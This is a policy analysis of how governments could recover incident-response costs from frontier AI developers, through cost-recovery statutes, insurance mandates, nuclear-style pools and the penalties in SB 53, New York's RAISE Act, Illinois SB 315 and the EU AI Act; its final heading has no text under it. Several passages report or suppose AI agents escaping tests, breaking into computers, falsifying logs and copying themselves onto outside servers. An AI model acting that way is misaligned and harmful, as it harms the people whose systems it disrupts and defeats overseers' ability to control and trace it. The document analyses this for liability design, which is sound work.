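In 2024, British Columbia introduced a much broader bill, Bill 12, the Public Health Accountability and Cost Recovery Act. It would have covered nearly any product or service that caused disease or injury, or a risk of either. The province could have claimed for programmes run through education authorities as well as for health care, and its own certificate would have been conclusive proof of what it had spent. The government put the bill on hold, and the legislature did not enact it before that year's election.

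Feder's law firm has defended companies against tobacco and opioid claims for decades, which may have influenced his description of the bill as sweeping. But his summary of its terms suggests the bill would have suited the Tumbler Ridge case well. The province could have claimed for counselling and other services without facing an American rule about fire departments. It would still have had to prove that OpenAI broke a duty, and a court might have doubted that a new school building counts as a "program" or "service".

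### The Cosmos 954 cleanup

Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a small nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada on January 24, 1978, and scattered radioactive debris. Canadian teams, with American help, searched for the pieces until October. Canada spent almost C$14 million but claimed only C$6,041,174.70 from the Soviet Union. It limited the claim largely to its extra costs, leaving out much of what it would have spent anyway on staff and equipment.

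Canada relied partly on a 1972 treaty that makes a country strictly liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground. The treaty defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property, and does not mention the cost of a search. Canada therefore had to argue that the debris had damaged its property by making some of its land unfit for use. In April 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million in full settlement, without admitting liability. This was about half of what Canada had claimed and a little over a fifth of what it had spent.

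Both gaps have equivalents in an AI incident. A state that relied on a general word like "damage" would face the same kind of dispute Canada did, this time over whether the cost of searching for a rogue agent qualifies. It would also have to decide how to treat the time of salaried staff. A government analyst who spends a month on an incident costs the state no extra wages, but other work goes undone. A statute could allow a standard hourly rate for such staff, so that the state doesn't recover more by hiring contractors instead.

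### What the drafters would have to decide

The simplest trigger for cost recovery would be a critical safety incident under SB 53, since developers must already report those. But this would leave out many expensive events, probably including the Hugging Face break-in. A better trigger would be an AI system's unauthorized access to, or disruption of, someone else's computers, combined with a minimum amount of public spending. A legislature could add weapons assistance and physical harm as separate triggers.

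Strict liability suits agents that a developer runs itself, because the developer chose the test, holds the records and can stop the run. It is harder to justify when a customer runs the model, or when someone has downloaded it and removed its safeguards. Under a negligence standard, a developer that took reasonable care would not be liable in those cases.

**Near misses.** Suppose a developer reports that a model may have copied itself onto outside servers. The state disconnects its water-treatment computers for a day, then learns that no copy exists. Section 13009 would be a poor model for recovering the state's costs because it requires a fire. Another California law, section 13009.6, lets agencies recover the cost of preventing a release of hazardous substances. According to FindLaw's text, it requires negligence, a "real and imminent threat" to health and safety, and either a necessary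 evacuation or a spread of the danger beyond its origin. Disconnecting the water-treatment computers could serve as the equivalent of an evacuation.

Charging for near misses might make developers slower to report them. Under the Oil Pollution Act, a company that fails to report a spill loses its liability limit. An AI statute could adopt a similar rule and also reduce the bill for a developer that reports promptly, if the alarm was reasonable when it was raised.

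**Recoverable costs and proof.** The statute should name police, emergency medical care, public cyber teams, outside contractors and investigation, because a court could read a general phrase narrowly. A California law on hazardous materials also lets local agencies recover interest and reasonable lawyers' fees but, according to Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 25403.5*, not the cost of goods and services they bought in breach of procurement rules. That exclusion would matter for AI incidents, where a state might hire a forensic company overnight and at any price.

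Under section 13009.1, the agency must prove both liability and the amount. Bill 12, by contrast, makes a certificate of costs conclusive, and a developer could fairly object that such a certificate would leave it no way to challenge inflated costs. A reasonable compromise would be to presume that itemized and audited costs are correct but let the developer rebut that presumption.

Section 13009.1 also bars prosecutors from using what a defendant says in the cost-recovery case as evidence in a criminal case over the same conduct. AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own incidents, so this protection may lead them to disclose more. But a prosecutor might later have to show that the evidence in a criminal case came from another source.

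**Defences.** A defendant escapes liability under Superfund by proving that an act of God, an act of war or an unconnected third party was the sole cause. The third-party defence also requires proof of due care, and generally fails if the third party acted in connection with a contract with the defendant. Most chatbot users have accepted the developer's terms of service. If a legislature copied the clause unchanged, courts could have to decide whether a user who misuses a chatbot is acting "in connection with" a contract.

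A frontier AI bill published by the New York State Senate has more suitable wording. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could get in similar form from other public sources. It also excludes harm caused in combination with other software, if the model did not contribute materially. Both exclusions could become defences to a claim for response costs.

**Cap.** The offshore-rig rule, which limits liability for damages but not for removal costs, would be a good starting point. If a cap also covers response costs, the public pays everything above it. The case for a cap is stronger for small developers, which could fail after a single large incident. A statute could reserve the cap for them, since SB 53 already separates large frontier developers from the rest. No cap should apply in cases of gross negligence or concealment.

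The drafters would also have to decide whether insurance may cover the debt. Under a California law that charges drunk drivers for emergency responses, the debt "shall not be insurable" (Public.Law, *CA Gov't Code section 53154*). This keeps the financial pressure on the driver. A similar ban could backfire for AI developers, since an uninsured company may be unable to pay after a disaster.

**Who may sue.** Only the federal government can use section 317 of the Stafford Act, while section 13009 is open to federal, state, county and private agencies. Section 13009's approach fits AI incidents better, because a county hospital or a city police force may bear most of the cost. It also lets agencies that worked on the same fire choose one of them to sue for all, with each agency's total itemized. That would help prevent two agencies from claiming the same expense. Superfund goes further by letting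 private parties recover their costs, and a similar clause for AI could have let Hugging Face recover the cost of its outside forensic specialists.

### A $12 million invoice

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and disables the computers of a state's public hospitals for three days. The state bills the developer $12 million. It paid forensic contractors $4 million to remove the agent. Diverting patients cost $5 million, of which $3 million went to ambulances and emergency care elsewhere and $2 million was income the hospitals lost from cancelled operations. Police spent $2 million controlling access to the hospitals and directing traffic, and an investigation into the cause cost $1 million.

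The fire and Superfund laws would not apply to AI incidents as written, so this section assumes that a legislature has copied each of them and substituted "AI incident" for the fire or the chemical release. The Stafford Act could apply as written if the president declared an emergency.

| Item | Fire model | Superfund model | Stafford Act, section 317 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic contractors, $4m | Yes, like firefighting | Yes, as removal | No, unless the developer intended the emergency |
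| Ambulances and emergency care, $3m | Yes, as emergency medical services | Doubtful | No, unless intended |
| Lost hospital income, $2m | No | No | No |
| Police, $2m | Doubtful, unless they carried out rescues | Probably, as control of access to the site | No, unless intended |
| Investigation, $1m | Yes, under the companion section | Yes, if it served the cleanup or the recovery of its costs | No, unless intended, and doubtful even then |
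| **Likely recovery after an accident** | **$8m if the developer was negligent, otherwise nothing** | **$7m, even if the developer was careful** | **Nothing** |

Emergency care costs would be harder to recover under a statute modeled on Superfund, because that law deals with contamination. American courts have generally refused to treat medical monitoring of exposed people as a cleanup cost, and a judge could likewise refuse to cover care for patients displaced by a cyberattack. Police costs would be easier to recover, since Superfund's definition of removal includes security measures that limit access to a site.

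The lost income cannot be recovered under either model because it was not money spent on the response. The hospitals might recover it in a separate claim for damages, although courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. Adding the Oil Pollution Act's clause on extra public services would probably make the police item recoverable under the fire model and bring the total to $10 million.

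Even if the developer had caused the emergency on purpose, the state could not use section 317. The federal government typically reimburses at least 75 percent of eligible emergency costs. If everything except the lost income were eligible, a 75 percent reimbursement would be $7.5 million, and the federal government could sue the developer for that amount. The state would still bear the remaining $4.5 million.

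### Does the pollution analogy hold?

Superfund depends on physical facts. Investigators can find the site, test the soil, match the chemicals to a list of hazardous substances, and test again to see whether the cleanup worked. An AI incident may leave no contaminated site and no substance to measure. An agent can run on rented servers in several countries and be gone within hours, and there is no comparable list of hazardous model behaviours.

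The analogy works reasonably well for computer intrusions. The affected machines are like the site, and stolen credentials and access logs are like the chemical traces. Logs can be better evidence than a leaking barrel, because they may record who did what and when. Matching credentials revealed the source of the Hugging Face break-in, for example. But agents can falsify records, as some did in that case. An AI statute would therefore need a duty to preserve logs, and perhaps a presumption against a developer that destroys them.

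It is harder to tell when a network cleanup is finished than when a groundwater cleanup is. An engineer can test groundwater against a legal limit, but no single test proves that a network is free of hidden access points, so a cautious agency could keep searching for months at the developer's expense. The statute could require a response plan, similar to Superfund's national contingency plan, under which an independent expert certifies when further searching is no longer reasonable.

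The responsible party can also be harder to identify than at a waste site. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that AI systems built by many companies across several countries undermine the law's assumption that harm can be traced through a chain of causes. One example is a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the company that deployed it is a fairly clear defendant, but the original developer's legal responsibility is unsettled. A legislature could name both as liable parties, as Superfund does with owners and transporters, but it would then need rules for dividing the costs between them.

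The analogy is weakest when the harm comes from what a chatbot told someone. In the Tumbler Ridge case, there is no network to clean, and the dispute is over how the shooter's conversations and OpenAI's silence affected one person's decisions. British Columbia's tobacco law is also a poor fit, because its statistical method relies on decades of research into large populations of smokers, and a single shooting provides no comparable evidence. The method could become useful if millions of people used similar chatbots and researchers could measure an increase in a particular injury among them. For a single act of violence, a province would still have to prove how the chatbot affected what happened.

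## Can developers be made to pay before an incident happens?

A right to recover costs is worth little if the company that owes the money can't pay. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard account of the problem in 1986. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it treats any larger harm as costing only that much. It then takes too little care, does too much of the dangerous activity and buys too little insurance.

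Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance each year of causing $20 billion in harm. A safeguard costing $50 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $100 million of expected harm a year. But the developer can lose only its $2 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected losses by just $10 million a year, and it doesn't install it. Now suppose the law makes the developer insure the full $20 billion, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. Installing the safeguard would then cut the annual premium from $200 million to $100 million, saving the developer twice what the safeguard costs.

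*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports strong evidence of this problem in studies of environmental damage, and cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 paper on oil and gas drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can help. In theory, a poor company also has a reason to be more careful, because it might have lost the money it spends on precautions in bankruptcy anyway. But this reduces the effective cost of precautions only in proportion to the chance of bankruptcy, so it hardly matters for rare disasters.

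### Could frontier developers pay $20 billion?

The same paper tests whether AI companies are judgment-proof. Its author, Cristian Trout, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research. He chose a bill of $20 billion because that is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He used figures from mid-2025:

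- Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could almost certainly pay, since each had assets and revenues in the hundreds of billions.
- OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed by raising more capital, but frightened investors could have pushed them into bankruptcy instead.
- Elon Musk's xAI had little revenue, but it had a very rich backer and a large data centre.
- Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere, with annualized revenues of about $30 million and $100 million, probably could not have paid.

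OpenAI and Anthropic have grown enormously since Trout put OpenAI's 2024 revenue at $3.7 billion and Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion. Axios, citing unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), reported a figure almost twenty times as high for OpenAI. Reuters, citing one source in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (2026), reported similar growth for Anthropic. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September. Either company could now probably raise $20 billion in normal times. But high revenue doesn't guarantee available cash, and the incident that created the debt would also scare off lenders and investors. A $200 billion disaster could still bankrupt either company.

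Trout now considers the race for market share and overconfidence bigger problems for the industry than judgment-proofness (a company's inability to pay the damages it owes), which his earlier work treated as the main one. He doubts that Musk or OpenAI's Sam Altman would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Each company also does too little safety research, because the research benefits rivals who did not pay for it.

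Revenue growth since then strengthens his conclusion for the largest companies, which could easily pay the $12 million hospital bill in the earlier example. Collecting in advance matters more for small developers and very large disasters.

### Supervision charges in New York and Illinois

The simplest way to collect in advance is to charge developers for being supervised. Two states will start doing so on January 1, 2027.

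New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under section 1428, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the program's operating expenses. Those expenses include direct and indirect costs, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the charge more narrowly, as covering the department's cost of administering the disclosure duties.

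Illinois's governor signed a similar law, SB 315, on July 6, according to ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the text of the law, requires each large frontier developer to pay a pro rata share of the estimated cost of administering the act that year, plus any shortfall from earlier years, rather than a fixed fee. The fee section does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or simply the number of developers. A developer that hasn't paid may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

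The Illinois fee goes to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) explains. Although that agency also helps the state respond to disasters, the act limits the fee to the expenses of "administering this Act". That would cover keeping the register and reading incident reports, but almost certainly not sending staff to a hospital whose computers an AI agent had disabled, because that is emergency work under other laws. If an incident created a lot of extra paperwork, the agency could recover the overspend the following year, but it would have to bill every large developer, including those that had nothing to do with the incident.

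New York's charge is no better suited to emergencies, since it pays for a program at a financial regulator. Neither state can use its charge to build a reserve for emergency response. The charges also do little directly to encourage developers to be careful, because the agency bases them on its own budget and neither law offers a discount for a good safety record.

A legislature could raise the annual charge to fund an emergency reserve, modeled on the federal oil spill fund. But Trout (2025) criticizes such funds because a flat tax charges careful and careless companies the same amount, and says the funds make sense only alongside strict regulation.

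### What insurers cover now

Few insurance policies mentioned AI explicitly in late 2025, according to Trout's market survey. Developers relied on three older kinds of policy. Technology errors and omissions cover might pay if an agent gave a customer wrong information or put a bug in the customer's code. General liability cover might pay if an agent in a physical product injured someone. Some cyber policies might pay if a badly built agent made a data breach worse, though this was unusual.

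Insurance brokers expected these policies to cover most of the AI losses seen by then, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright claims. Courts also tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. But insurers were adding exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, was preparing generative AI exclusions for general liability policies.

Catastrophes are largely uninsured. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover many of the disasters that frontier AI laws address. Policies also cap the total payout for a single error, however many people sue over it.

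Insurers would probably refuse to cover an AI catastrophe, or charge a great deal to do so. Trout expects annual premiums above 10 percent of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber policies. At 10 percent, $20 billion of cover would cost $2 billion a year. The expected loss in the example at the start of this section was a tenth of that premium, so most of the premium could reflect the insurer's uncertainty.

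### Compulsory insurance or proof of funds

A judgment-proof company has little reason to insure against debts it will never pay, so legislators would have to require it. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a requirement for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability would have three features:

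- It would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.
- It would be exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer and not against its customers or suppliers.
- It would have a cap, well above what the developer could pay from its own funds, because insurers will not accept unlimited risk at an affordable price.

The legislature would set the cap and the insurer would set the premium. The victims and the public would bear any losses above the cap. Without a cap, the developer would owe those losses too, until it went bankrupt.

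An insurance premium turns a distant, uncertain loss into a yearly bill. Trout thinks this would help most with companies that underestimate the danger, which may also be the ones that move fastest and lead the market. An insurer with billions at stake would also have reason to inspect a developer's testing and insist on changes.

How well an insurance mandate works depends largely on its details. Trout's later paper describes a bad version that covers many small risks, requires only about $100 million of coverage and accepts almost any insurer. Insurers would compete for customers by charging too little, and would learn about the risk only as claims arrived. The biggest developers would buy their coverage from insurers they own, so no outsider would check them. Trout prefers a law that covers only catastrophes, requires much more coverage and bars developers from relying on their own insurance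 subsidiaries.

Such a law should also state that the policy must cover governments' response costs. Liability policies typically cover "damages", and an insurer could argue that a bill for police overtime doesn't count as damages.

Alternatively, the law could require proof of funds, allowing a company to train or run a frontier model only if it held, say, $5 billion in assets that a court could reach. The legislature would set the amount, and nobody would price the risk. The developer would stay careful because its own money was at stake, but no insurer would inspect its work. If the loss exceeded everything the company owned, the victims and the public would bear the rest.

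Economic theory does not clearly favour either asset requirements or insurance. Research that Trout cites suggests that asset requirements may work better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mainly controls how bad the accident gets. A frontier developer controls both, since better isolation makes an escape less likely and better monitoring lets staff stop an escaped agent sooner.

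### The nuclear model

American nuclear plants could not get insurance at first, because insurers had no record of accidents from which to set a price. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now provides two layers of cover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission last raised the amounts in 2023 and 2024:

1. The owner of each large nuclear plant buys $500 million of private liability insurance for the site.
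2. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor and about $25 million per reactor in any year.

With about 95 reactors, the second layer comes to roughly $15 billion. The owners have promised in advance to pay this money but have not put it in a fund, and at the yearly limit they would take more than six years to pay it all. Liability stops when both layers run out, and Congress then decides whether to provide more.

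The act also lets a state claim the costs of some near misses, which solves a problem with other laws described in earlier sections. Its definition of liability includes a state's reasonable additional costs of responding to a nuclear incident or a precautionary evacuation.

American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums based on their findings. Plant owners also monitor one another. Many belong to a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which covers some other risks. Members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. In one case, the institute told a utility's board and the federal regulator that managers had ignored its warnings, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

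Trout calls the nuclear system a successful precedent for AI. The system has done well on inspection and accident prevention, but its ability to pay for a catastrophe is untested. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American commercial plant, cost insurers only about $71 million, and no accident has drawn on the second layer.

The second layer would also be harder to copy. The nuclear industry can spread a loss over about 95 reactors, but there are only a handful of large frontier developers, so each would have to promise far more money. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls civilian nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI, but says that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear.

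### A mutual insurer for AI developers

Frontier developers could also set up their own mutual insurer. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes one that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. It argues that courts are slow and poorly equipped for this work, and that most lawsuits end in settlements negotiated by lawyers, without any expert investigation of what went wrong.

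In a mutual, the members or their elected board approve the premiums. If claims exceed the mutual's reserves, it can draw on reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or, if its rules allow, ask members for more money. If these sources run out, claimants go unpaid unless the developer that caused the harm can cover the difference.

Members of a mutual insurer have good reason to police one another because each pays for the others' accidents. They also understand the technology better than an outside insurer would. Trout (2025) notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals.

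A mutual could also protect its members at the public's expense. If developers are liable only when they are careless, and courts judge carelessness by normal industry practice, members save money by keeping those standards low. Trout sees this danger with any insurer that dominates its market. It is one of his reasons for favouring strict liability, under which lower standards would not reduce what the mutual pays.

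### A $20 billion loss under four designs

Suppose the developer from the first example, which has $2 billion in assets, is one of six large developers in the country and causes $20 billion in harm. Under the nuclear design, the $500 million private policy stays in place and each developer contributes up to $1 billion. The coverage amounts in this example are invented.

| Design | Developer pays | Insurers and other developers pay | Nobody pays |
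|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision charge only | $2bn, then bankruptcy | Nothing | $18bn |
| Proof of $5bn in funds | $5bn, after raising another $3bn before it could operate | Nothing | $15bn |
| Compulsory insurance for $10bn, no cap on liability | $2bn, then bankruptcy | $10bn | $8bn |
| Nuclear design, with liability capped at the total of the two layers | $1bn | $5.5bn | $13.5bn |

The nuclear design leaves a large shortfall here, even though each developer pays more than six times the charge per reactor. It also lets the developer at fault survive with half its assets. A mutual could produce almost any of these results, depending on its reserves and how much it can demand from its members.

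Compulsory insurance leaves the smallest gap, mainly because the example assumes that someone will sell a $10 billion policy.

### Can anyone price the risk?

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but there has not yet been an AI catastrophe. They can instead model how an accident might happen, as they do for nuclear plants. Trout's review of past cases suggests that this modeling works reasonably well for dangers that insurers have recognized, even if the probabilities are uncertain. It failed for dangers they hadn't thought about, such as the September 11 attacks and the long business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic. The Hugging Face incident may therefore help insurers by giving them a well-documented example of how agents can escape from a test.

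Correlated losses are harder to deal with. A house fire in Ohio doesn't make the houses an insurer covers in Texas more likely to burn, but a flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of businesses on the same day. Developers also use similar methods, so several could have the same flaw. And a disaster that destroyed investors' confidence in AI could leave every member of a shared pool short of cash when they had to pay for the damage. Policy limits cap the insurer's losses, but someone else has to bear the rest.

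### Moral hazard and small developers

An insured developer may become careless because someone else will pay, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers can respond by inspecting the developer, raising its premium and making it pay the first part of each loss. Trout accepts that these tools reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Gabriel Weil, another scholar of AI liability, would have insurance pay only after the developer's own assets are exhausted. That preserves the developer's reason to be careful, but a state might have to wait for the developer to go bankrupt before the insurer pays.

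Compulsory insurance could also keep new companies out of the market. At a 10 percent premium, $20 billion of cover would have cost Cohere about twenty times its mid-2025 revenue. Trout (2024) responds that AI development tends towards monopoly anyway, but that is a weak defence of a rule that could speed up the trend. Exempting small developers would lower the barrier, but they are the companies most likely to be judgment-proof. A better rule would base the required cover on how dangerous a model is, so that a small company with a less dangerous model could buy a smaller policy.

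### The public backstop

The public is likely to bear part of a very large loss however the scheme is designed. Some countries have agreed to this by treaty. Under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, private insurance covers at least €700 million, the national government at least €500 million more, and the member countries together at least another €300 million, according to Tran. Tran warns that an AI version would first need an agreed definition of an incident and a way to match the cover to the incident's severity.

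Critics can fairly call a cap on liability a subsidy, since the developer keeps its profits while the public carries the largest risks. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays, and that the benefits of AI justify keeping premiums affordable. But shareholders normally lose everything in a bankruptcy, whereas under a cap they may keep a valuable company. His argument therefore works only if the cap is higher than what the developer could pay on its own. He recommends such a cap, but Congress could easily set a lower one under pressure from the industry.

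Trout also suggests that governments charge for the backstop. The government would act as insurer of last resort for disasters too large for the private market, and developers would pay it premiums based on their risk. It could spend the premiums on safety work. Unlike the New York and Illinois charges, this would reward developers for taking care. But officials would have to price risks that private insurers had declined, and if they charged too little, the subsidy would remain.

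## What penalties do the frontier AI laws set, and for what conduct?

Unlike insurance and reserve funds, which cover the costs of an incident, civil penalties apply only when a developer breaks a rule. Like California's SB 53, the frontier AI laws of New York and Illinois penalize a large frontier developer for failing to publish or follow its own safety policy or to report incidents, but not for the incident itself. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to reduce the risks from their most powerful models, and it allows much larger fines.

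The table compares SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and Article 101 of the EU's AI Act. Article 101 applies to providers of "general-purpose" AI models, the EU's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 101 |
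|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can owe a penalty** | Frontier developers with over $500m in annual revenue | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models, whatever their revenue |
| **Punishable acts** | Not publishing or sending a required document; a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework; not reporting an incident; departing from one's own framework | Same four | Same four, plus skipping the annual audit | Breaking the act's rules for these models; withholding information or access; ignoring a corrective measure |
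| **Maximum** | $1m per violation | $1m for the first violation | $1m for the first violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| **Repeat violations** | No increase | $3m each | $3m each | No separate maximum |
| **Daily penalty** | None | $1,000 for a missing or uncorrected disclosure statement | Same | No daily rate |
| **What sets the amount** | Severity of the violation | Same | Same | Nature, gravity and duration; proportionality; the provider's commitments |
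| **Who enforces** | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court; financial regulator for daily penalties | Attorney general, in court; emergency management agency for daily penalties | European Commission, with review by the EU's Court of Justice |
| **Can individuals sue?** | Only employees, over retaliation | No | No | The article gives no such right |
| **Where the money goes** | Not specified | Not specified | A fund linked to the attorney general | Normally the EU budget |
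| **In effect from** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 | August 2, 2026 |

### When a company's own policy becomes the rule

Most violations under the state laws concern information, such as a missing document or a late report. An attorney general can prove these without showing that anyone was in danger. Only the duty to follow a "frontier AI framework" deals with how a company runs its models.

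The framework is a safety policy that the developer writes and publishes. It must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what protections it then applies, how it secures the model's weights, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally evades human oversight. The laws let the developer decide most of the specifics. If the framework promises that every autonomous agent will run on machines without internet access, connecting one to the internet is a violation. The attorney general would have a much harder case if the framework promised only "appropriate isolation".

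This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague. New York's law leaves slightly less room for vagueness, since a developer there must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California and Illinois require it to describe only how it "approaches" them. A developer can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

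The framework also deals only with catastrophic risk, so an agent's break-in to a single company's computers may not breach any promise in it. The ban on misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, and it excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Illinois has the best way to find out whether a developer kept its promises. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it the unredacted documents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. A bad audit is not itself a violation, but the auditor must describe any material departures from the developer's promises, and the developer must send a redacted copy of the report to the attorney general. That report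 could become the main evidence in a penalty case.

All three laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and forbid it to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses for these duties cover only large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue could hide a fatal loss of control over its model and owe nothing under these clauses, so prosecutors would have to rely on other laws.

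### What is one violation?

None of the three state laws defines what counts as one violation, so a developer that leaves a required document off its website for six months may have committed one violation or one for each day. New York and Illinois set a $1,000 daily penalty, but it applies only to the statement of ownership and contact details that a large developer must file with the state.

The laws of New York and Illinois also don't specify when a violation counts as "subsequent". If an attorney general proved three violations in one lawsuit, the maximum penalty in California would be $3 million. In the other two states, it would be $7 million if the second and third violations count as subsequent, but perhaps only $3 million if the higher rate requires an earlier judgment.

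The size of the penalty, up to the maximum, depends on how severe the violation was. Harm cannot trigger a penalty by itself, but a court could reasonably treat a failure to report as more severe, and set a higher penalty, if people died while the state was unaware of the incident.

Illinois deposits the penalties it collects into the Attorney General Court Ordered and Voluntary Compliance Payment Projects Fund. The act does not direct that money to the hospitals or emergency agencies that respond to an incident.

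### The European fines

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents.

The duty to reduce risks is the main difference from the American state laws. A provider that carefully follows a weak policy can still breach this duty. An incident could be strong evidence that the provider's safeguards were inadequate, but it doesn't prove a breach by itself, because the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

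Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. When setting the fine, the Commission must take into account the provider's commitments, including those in the EU's code of practice for these models. A good safety policy can therefore lower a European fine but does not rule one out.

For a company with €10 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum is €300 million. The €15 million alternative sets the maximum only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover. Most of those companies would not face the state penalties in the United States.

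The duties in the European rules apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so they may not cover an unreleased research model like the one that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

### SB 1047 required harm or imminent danger

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30 percent for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The bill covered newly trained models whose computing power cost more than $100 million, so the maximum for a first violation involving one of them would have been more than $10 million.

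Under the final text, these penalties applied only to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent risk to public safety. Harm without a violation did not lead to these penalties, but releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm was itself a violation.

SB 53 and SB 1047 treat the same companies very differently. If a developer forgets to publish its framework and no one is affected, it can owe up to $1 million under SB 53 but would have owed no percentage penalty under SB 1047. A developer that carelessly releases a dangerous model may owe nothing under SB 53 if its framework never promised the missing safeguard. Under SB 1047, the state could have sought up to $50 million if the release caused deaths and the model had cost $500 million in computing.

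Amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

### How New York's maximums fell

New York made the same cut to its penalties after the legislature had passed the RAISE Act. In July 2025, while the bill awaited the governor's decision, Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2025) listed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These are 10 and 30 percent of $100 million, the computing cost above which the bill treated a model as a frontier model. The bill would also have let the attorney general ask a court for an order against the developer.

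Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The agreed maximum penalties were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If so, the higher maximum was probably a concession to the legislators.

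Her objection explains the change in the duties better than the change in the amounts, since legislators can clarify a vague duty without cutting the penalty by 90 percent. They more likely lowered the amounts to match California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment also copied California's $500 million revenue threshold. The legislators' own reasons are less clear. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the original act, introduced the amending bill in January 2026. Its ten findings, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), give greater transparency as the aim and do not mention the size of the penalties.

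The act that Hochul signed prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Orrick (2026) explains. A developer could have broken that rule before anyone was hurt, even if it had followed its own policy. The amendment also removed this ban and the penalty clause's mention of court orders.

The original act might still not have covered a model's escape during testing. An early draft published by the New York State Senate excluded evaluating a model from its definition of "deploy". But that draft defined a reportable incident more broadly, to include a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was injured.

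Illinois adopted New York's amended figures. Its legislators amended other parts of the bill, clarifying the audit rules and ruling out private lawsuits, to meet concerns from Senate Republicans, the AI company Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency, the Daily Herald reported. At the signing ceremony, Attorney General Kwame Raoul called the penalties "a beginning step" and said one could argue that $3 million was not enough, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

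### One escaped model under three laws

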